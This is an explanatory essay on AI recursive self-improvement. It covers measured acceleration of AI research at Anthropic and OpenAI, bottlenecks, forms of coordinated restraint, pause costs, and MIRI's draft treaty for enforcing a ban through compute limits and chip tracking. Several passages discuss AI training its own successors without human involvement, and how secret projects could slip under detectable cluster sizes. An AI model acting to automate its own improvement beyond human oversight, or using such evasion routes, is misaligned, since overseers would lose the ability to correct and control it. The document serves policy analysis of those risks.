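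Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Such polls warrant caution. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of the company's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing of the questions. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, while believing that the tools made them faster. AI has improved too much since early 2025 for the 19% to apply now, but people may still misjudge how much it helps them.

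Two of Anthropic's tests don't rely on people's impressions. In one, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and instructs it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast, on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

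This does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic advises readers not to rely on the absolute figure. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. It shows very rapid progress on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

The other test concerns judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed a model the work up to that point and had it propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

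A model can outperform a researcher without having better judgement if the test includes only moments when the researcher made a mistake. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview's rates of 64% and about 20% held across all research, researchers would have to err in over 68% of their decisions for it to make the better choice more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, because both models faced the same moments.

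Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could achieve. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

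### An outside estimate of the speed-up

These figures all come from the company that sells the model, and none measures how fast AI as a whole is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses both problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude.

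METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

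The speed-up must also come from AI to support premise 4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

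Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. He also points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, and that only the unreleased models rule this out.

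The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already reached the level of "dramatic acceleration" defined in its own safety policy. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

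A single doubling in the pace of research is not enough to establish whether self-improvement compounds. A useful tool could double the pace once and leave it there, whereas in a compounding process the faster progress would produce a further speed-up, and then another. Distinguishing the two requires a series of measurements, and even then the answer depends on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where computers' ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Because the rating scale is logarithmic, the odds of beating a given opponent have risen exponentially over the same period.

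METR's finding also does not show what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue without any growth in outside inputs. Ruling out *faster* growth in compute as the cause does not show whether the acceleration would continue if compute stopped growing.

### Which parts of research AI can do

OpenAI's measurements show how uneven the automation of research is. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the company's figures for code and experiments.

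A follow-up in November reported OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

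Full RSI would require long chains of such tasks. If a project consisted of five in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would finish it unaided about 2% of the time. In March the figure would have been about 0.06%, so moderate gains in reliability can make a very large difference to long projects. An agent that can notice a failure and try again will do better than these figures.

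OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. This division of labour may not last. On Anthropic's 129 detours, the best model's share of wins rose by 13 percentage points in five months, so the 20% from the control set may already be out of date.

Better AI systems are not automatically better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improvement methods, distinguishes an AI agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. An improver that follows a fixed procedure may produce a series of better agents without getting better itself. Unreliable feedback can also lead an improver to make harmful changes, and the errors can build up over many rounds.

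Progress has also made measurement harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months, but Ord notes that the tasks go up to only 16 hours. He adds that even if the measure rose to infinity, it would mean only that a model had become perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind.

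### What still slows the loop

When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's engineers already produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The company has responded with an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

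Human review is the easiest bottleneck to remove, since a company can decide to do less of it, at some risk. Limited computing power is harder to overcome, because agents can propose far more experiments than a company has chips to run, and a large training run takes months however quickly an AI designs it. Anthropic lists chip production, electricity and the connections between chips among the things that could stall progress. These constraints are also the most likely to set a minimum generation time, which is why Ord suggests requiring developers to report how long each kind of training takes.

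A less visible limit is that many tasks lack clear scores. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems where a computer can check the answer. Ord suspects that performance could level off in domains without such checks, even with unlimited computing power. Most of the evidence so far, including METR's estimate, concerns tasks with clear answers, so it cannot show whether Ord is right. Anthropic thinks judgement may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. It also argues that most progress consists of many small improvements, so AI could greatly speed up research without having any brilliant ideas.

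METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding about the near future, but one of the hardest to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

### Whether each gain makes stopping harder

Amdahl's law implies that the more of its research a developer has automated, the more it gains from automating another tenth. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, raising AI's share from 50% to 60% would take research from 2 to 2.5 times its original speed. Going from 80% to 90% would take it from 5 to 10 times, and at 99% it would reach 100 times. In practice AI's share would also take some time, so the gains would be smaller, but a company would have the least reason to stop just before automating the last human steps, where the loss of oversight would matter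 most.

Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for the computing used to build the next ones. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. According to a passage about Anthropic's plans quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Claude will eventually find "compute multipliers entirely by itself", meaning methods that get more out of the same chips.

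Companies may also come to depend on AI for the research itself. One Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. If that becomes normal, researchers who went back to working without AI would be slower and out of practice, and they would be working on a codebase written mostly by Claude.

Some effects work against continued self-improvement. Running the agents is expensive, with some OpenAI researchers using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. A developer with a comfortable lead also has less to gain from another risky step, as in the earlier examples of an agent that is already doing well and a leader that pauses while the laggard races. Each gain by the leader may therefore increase the pressure on its rivals more than on itself. Gains can also cause alarm. Anthropic published its figures alongside a call for the option to slow down, and OpenAI wrote that its reasons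 for automating research do not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

These worries have not slowed either company, which suggests that the incentive to continue is currently stronger. The social reading of premise 4 therefore has better support than the technical one, because this incentive is already visible, while the claim that progress is compounding rests on only one estimate of the pace of research. But RSI can strengthen the incentive to continue and still depend on outside supplies. Every round uses chips, electricity and money, and so far people decide whether to provide them.

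## What coordinated restraint means, and the case for and against it

People could stop RSI by withholding the chips, electricity and money it depends on. Premise 5 is that agreements to withhold them break down. Whether that is true depends partly on the kind of restraint the parties agree to, which can range from a slower schedule to a permanent ban.

### Five forms of restraint

| Form | What developers agree to | Effect on RSI if they keep to it |
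|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Improve AI no faster than a set pace, such as one new generation of models a year | Delays it |
| Capability cap | Build nothing above a set level of ability | Prevents full RSI if the cap is low enough, for as long as it lasts |
| Conditional pause | Stop if a named event occurs, such as a failed safety test, and restart once a stated condition is met | Delays it |
| Ban until safety is shown | Build nothing of a certain kind until an independent judge accepts that it is safe | Delays it if anyone can show safety, and otherwise prevents it |
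| Permanent ban | Never build it | Prevents it |

A speed limit lets recursive self-improvement continue but gives people more time between rounds. Ord proved that a minimum time between generations also rules out infinite growth by a fixed date, though growth could still be very fast. Under a capability cap, AI could keep helping with research up to the cap.

The effect of banning RSI until it is shown to be safe depends on the standard of proof. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers still lack a clear way to reason about where RSI is likely to lead. If he is right, nobody can yet write the test for lifting such a ban, and it would work like a permanent ban until somebody does.

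Forms of restraint also differ in whom they bind. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay on slowing AI, distinguishes between government enforcement, voluntary coordination between companies, and individuals' refusal to work in the field. A voluntary pause affects only organisations that worry about AI risk, whereas a law also covers those that don't.

Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a leading company can "burn a lead" by slowing down to work on safety until its rivals catch up. The company doesn't need anyone else's consent, but a six-month lead gives it at most six months for this work.

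### Where to draw the line

A ban on full RSI needs a definition that an inspector could apply. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, offer a strict one, in which an AI system proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates a change to itself or its successor with no person involved.

| Case | Proposes | Implements | Evaluates | Integrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant writes a function that a researcher asked for | Person | AI | Person | Person |
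| AI runs tuning experiments, trying out training settings and ranking the results | AI, within limits that people set | AI | AI, by a score that people chose | Person |
| AI chooses research directions | AI | AI | AI | Person |
| AI trains its successor | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Only the last case is full RSI by this definition. A government that wanted a safety margin would probably allow only the assistant and the tuning experiments, because once AI chooses the research directions, people no longer decide what the research is for.

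Real laboratories don't fit neatly into one row. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee as saying that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments that humans direct. This work belongs with the tuning experiments. But if the AI began to suggest which experiments to run, and the researchers usually agreed, the company would gradually move into the third row without inventing anything or making any decision whose date an inspector could identify.

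The "person" in the last column may also have little time to judge each change. Somebody who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Measuring AI's share of the work is no easier. Ginns and colleagues report that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, but whether a company stayed under a legal limit of, say, 50% would depend on what counts as leading and how the company divides its work into tasks.

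Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, which matters for drafting a rule. If the law banned a model from training its own successor, a company could keep two families of models and have each train the other's successors. A rule against any AI training any other AI would close that gap but would also ban the automatic tuning programs that engineers used long before today's language models.

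The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to settle such questions. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the institute, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model might write billing software for a bank and direct experiments at a laboratory. According to the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". Governments that wanted to ban RSI now would therefore have to negotiate the threshold as well as the ban.

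### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known general argument that a civilisation may need the power to hold back a technology. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

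Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because other scientists would make the same discovery. Governments might ban glass and raid homes to find it, but many cities would still be destroyed. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few can make, and he attributes this difficulty to luck.

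He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. The default condition has three features.

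- *Limited policing.* States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
- *Limited global governance.* States have no reliable way to solve problems of coordination when their vital security interests are at stake.
- *Varied motives.* Many people and states act largely for money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

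Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He applies it briefly to AI, noting that the leader in a race to superintelligence might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor. Better global governance would address this. Policing individuals matters less while self-improving AI needs a large data centre, and would matter more if small groups could build it. Neither governance nor policing would help with a separate kind of vulnerability Bostrom describes, in which well-coordinated actors go ahead because they all wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks.

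Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that terms like "governance" and "diverse motivations" may mean something quite different for life unlike humans. A species whose members all wanted the same things would lack the third feature of the default condition from the start, so the hypothesis applies better to humanity than to technological civilisations in general. Nielsen also describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if the default condition continues. He sees a range of positions between the two.

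### What leaving that condition would cost

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would send a drone or the police if something looked suspicious. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

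The political drawbacks would be much greater. A despot could use the same system to prevent a revolt. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom lists these dangers without judging whether they outweigh the benefits, and suggests safeguards such as a surveillance system that works only when several independent bodies consent. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would do as well as a world government.

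A ban on RSI might need much less than this. Carlsmith thinks governments could track advanced chips without monitoring everybody, because only a few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But he expects that being highly confident nobody was secretly doing research on algorithms would require surveillance that is "extremely scary in itself".

He also worries about who would permit AI development to resume. A national regulator can judge a company's safety case without owning any AI, just as America's Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Rival states have no such neutral body between them. If the United States had to show its methods to inspectors, some of whom might work for China, it would expect those methods to leak. Rivals might avoid the problem by pooling their work in a single project, or one state might dominate the rest,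 but either outcome would concentrate power over AI.

### Preparing to stop

Carlsmith argues that some of these drawbacks are worth accepting because safety research takes time, even though AI can do much of it. If developers begin each stage before they know how to make it safe, some stage may be fatal. Opponents who admit that survival might require a slowdown, but still rule one out, are in effect choosing to die if a slowdown turns out to be necessary.

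This doesn't imply that developers should stop now. Carlsmith's firmest recommendation is "building the brakes", which means creating the ability to pause in case stronger evidence shows that one is necessary. People could support this even if they disagree about the present danger.

There are two reasons to start early. First, Bostrom notes that states may take decades to negotiate an agreement, while the time between seeing a danger clearly and needing protection from it could be short. Second, the option of restraint may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Cheaper training would be one example, since inspectors would have many more places to search.

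Preparing measures to enforce restraint creates a risk even if nobody uses them. Bostrom accepts that a surveillance system on standby makes oppression more likely, because somebody may later switch it on. A register of large chip clusters carries far less of this risk than cameras in homes, which is a reason to prepare the narrower measures first.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* takes no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but says the first guess should be "probably". It objects that people in AI safety have usually dismissed the idea before giving it much thought.

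### Whether the least cautious would catch up

If careful developers pause, others may use the time to overtake them. Carlsmith calculates how long catching up could take, using an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need a little over three halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. If AI-assisted research cut the halving time to four months, both periods would halve.

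Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, because research on algorithms needs computers for experiments. An agreement could also lower its limit on computing as algorithms improved. But at the eight-month rate, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6% of its starting level within five years, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips.

He takes seriously the danger that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states, and criticises advocates of restraint who deny any trade-off. The danger is greatest when one country restrains only its own companies. An agreement that stopped everyone at their current level would preserve the lead, at least until somebody cheated. Such an agreement could also be in each side's interest if the rivals are in an assurance game.

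### Stored-up computing power

Critics of pauses warn of an "overhang", in which computing power keeps growing while training is paused because factories keep making chips. Suppose the computing power available to a leading developer triples every year. After a three-year pause, its next model could use 27 times as much as its last. Without the pause, the developer would have taken three smaller steps and could have studied the model at each one. The extra chips could also run 27 times as many AI researchers, so RSI might resume at a much faster pace than before the pause.

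A pause may let weaker companies catch up with the leader. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes fewer safety precautions when its lead is small, so a narrower lead could also make the restart more dangerous.

One answer is to limit chip production as well as training, and another is to release the stored computing power gradually. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and would prefer restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with a safety standard that developers must meet before moving to the next. But a gradual release is possible only if the parties end the agreement deliberately. If it collapses, all the stored computing power becomes available at once, so the objection is most serious for long agreements that are likely to break down.

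### What waiting costs

Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes, so some people it would have saved could die during a pause. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that they should accept a delay of a few years at most. Even if the initial risk from AI is 99%, the case for delay depends on how fast that risk falls.

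As a first approximation, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than the background risk people face that year. Carlsmith puts the average person's background risk of death at 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million annual deaths among 8 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming people have 40 years left on average. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI.

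Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20%, and each year of safety research removes a fixed share of whatever risk remains. The table shows how long a pause is worth continuing under this rule.

| Yearly background risk | Research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year | Research removes half each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (a person's death, Bostrom) | No pause | 2 to 3 years |
| 0.75% (a person's death, Carlsmith) | 10 years | 4 years |
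| 0.1% (civilisation, Carlsmith) | 29 years | 7 years |

Someone who gives great weight to future generations should therefore accept a much longer pause than someone who counts only the living. Fast safety research can make a pause worthwhile when slow research would not, but it also lets a long pause end sooner.

The rule assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the background risk entirely and that nothing else would reduce it. Carlsmith notes that less powerful AI tools could bring some of the benefits during a pause, so people would lose less by waiting. Waiting would be more dangerous if those tools helped people make biological weapons. Ginns and colleagues would rather avoid the choice by overseeing RSI so that it happens more safely and people stay in control. That gives up less of the benefit, but it requires overseers who can keep pace with the research.

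### How long an agreement has to last

If an agreement has the same chance *q* of breaking down each year, the probability that it survives *n* years is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Length of agreement | Survival at 2% a year | Survival at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% | 77% |
| 10 years | 82% | 60% |
| 30 years | 55% | 21% |
| 100 years | 13% | 0.6% |

Over five years, the higher rate of breakdown lowers the agreement's chance of surviving by 13 percentage points. Over thirty years, it lowers that chance from slightly better than even to about one in five. An agreement has a 90% chance of lasting five years if its yearly risk of breakdown is about 2.1%, but the risk must be about 0.35% for the same chance of lasting thirty years. Small risks also add up across members. If any of five powers could end the agreement by leaving, and each had a 1% chance of leaving in a given year, the combined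 yearly risk would be about 4.9%.

How long restraint must last depends on what people plan to do with the time. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do most of the safety research, and thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, and he doubts that a ban could last for decades, because governments change and secret research is hard to detect. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether any achievable agreement would last long enough.

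An agreement that breaks down early may still have done some good. With a 5% yearly risk of collapse, an agreement meant to last thirty years would last about fifteen on average. Those fifteen years may help a great deal if safety research improves steadily, but they may not help at all if a plan produces results only in its twentieth year. The collapse would also release whatever computing power had built up.

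The strong version of premise 5, that restraint is bound to fail, follows if the yearly risk of failure never falls below some fixed level above zero, but not if the risk falls quickly enough. An agreement whose risk began at 5% and shrank by a tenth of its value each year would have about a 60% chance of lasting for ever. Habit and experienced inspectors might lower the risk in this way, while better algorithms would raise it by making cheating easier. If the risk began at 2% and rose by one percentage point a year, the agreement would have an 81% chance of surviving five years and a 0.4% chance of surviving thirty.

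## How a pause or ban could be checked and enforced

An agreement is more likely to last if its members can catch one another cheating. They must agree in advance on what the ban covers, when it starts and ends, who decides doubtful cases, how inspectors will find violations, and what happens to violators. If they set a limit that nobody can measure, an honest member cannot tell whether the others are holding back too, and in an assurance game that doubt is a reason to build.

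The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published two drafts of a treaty that is meant to settle how a ban would be checked and enforced. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's researchers revised it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both drafts borrow from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as did an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The MIRI drafts forbid superintelligence, which they define as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AI can automate AI research, so their agreement would also ban full RSI.

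### Counting operations and chips

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The MIRI drafts therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training and the number of AI chips that anyone may connect outside monitored sites. They count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
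| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Connecting chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, the banned level. A hobbyist could therefore train small models without permission, but a group using a small undeclared cluster would take a long time to reach the limit. That limit is low even by the standards of 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 operations.

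Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register of the chips. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

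Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Existing services such as ChatGPT could keep running, so inspectors must distinguish running a model from training one. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables would prevent training but still let models run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun declared work to see whether it matches the declaration. Training above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

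Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 could be found, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers.

### Restricting research

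Counting chips is not enough, because better algorithms let people do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, if an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s is safe today, the safe limit would fall to about five after a year and to less than one after three, and inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress.

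The drafts therefore restrict research too. Members could not work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, or on better AI chips. Work on AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

An algorithm takes up no space and draws no power, so inspectors would have to watch people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do algorithmic research. Under the earlier draft, inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The later draft adds a whitelist of approved training methods. Any other method in the code for a monitored run would be evidence of banned research. This would catch careless violators but miss anyone who used a new method only on a secret cluster.

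### Inspections, sanctions and force

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. A council of 15 states would approve each inspection by majority vote. Scher and colleagues replaced this council with one that initially has only two members, the United States and China. Each has a veto and runs its own checks on the other.

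Countries that don't join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but the most likely targets are non-members, who have made no such promise.

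Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse, so this rule too depends on the threat of force.

The treaty needs rules for outsiders because they can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would reach the American level in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. That might lengthen the six months, but it would not slow a rival that made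 its own discoveries.

### Objections to the MIRI plan

Some critics would rather let AI develop slowly under international control than stop it, and they complain that the MIRI plan offers no way to end its ban. Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Supporters add that the governing body could relax the limits once researchers produced convincing evidence of safety, and could give safety teams extra computing power in the meantime.

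The ban could be lifted, but it would slow the research that could meet the conditions for lifting it. The critics want to speed up safety research by using AI systems that are more capable than today's but still controllable. They also doubt that a ban would last for decades, because it often collapsed in their wargames. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the safety problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to help. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents outperformed two safety researchers, which gives the critics some support, although people chose the problem the agents worked on.

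Another objection is that the 16-chip limit is too strict. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 chips about a thousand years, and one critic thinks 64 chips would be safe. The drafters answer that the limit is meant to enforce a much lower ceiling of 10^24 operations.

The drafters' plan for research is less complete. A committee would decide which research counts as dangerous, but the drafters accept that they have not worked out what criteria it should use. They also recognise that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they expect a worse outcome if a private company builds superintelligence and between one and ten people control it.

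The council's voting rule may also make the limits less effective over time. The treaty's chief administrator could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. If they deadlocked while algorithms were still improving, the same limit on operations would allow more capable models every year.

### How algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit

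In December 2026 Anthropic released figures that show how quickly a fixed limit on training compute can become outdated. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, was responding to OpenAI's proposal for limits that companies could share (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports his disclosure that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

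Anthropic said that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, but a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the strongest models could have used more. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for regulation in California. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that this threshold can miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

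A secret project would need fewer chips than these limits might suggest. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 6,400 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in six months, and about 640 could perform 10^25. Both clusters are smaller than the 10,000-chip cluster that intelligence services can probably find. These are minimum figures, because the project would also need computing power for experiments before the main run.

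MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations leaves more room, but it too would become less effective as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, a legal run would match one of today's 10^26 runs in a little over four years. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace, it would take about two. The treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms. The limit on operations is easy to check, but it protects anyone only as long as the research restriction, which is hard to check, also holds.

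backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One example is Plan A, a proposal from Lifland and colleagues under which developers would publish their algorithms while governments watched the large clusters. One reply infers that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's writers had hoped, because secret projects are easier than they assumed. The reply that questioned "most" is less worried. It guesses that a model as strong as Anthropic's best would still take about 10^26 operations even with the latest methods, in which case large clusters still matter.

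### Limiting ability instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting limits partly by "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR who thinks this is much better than counting operations alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on loss would cover those gains. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

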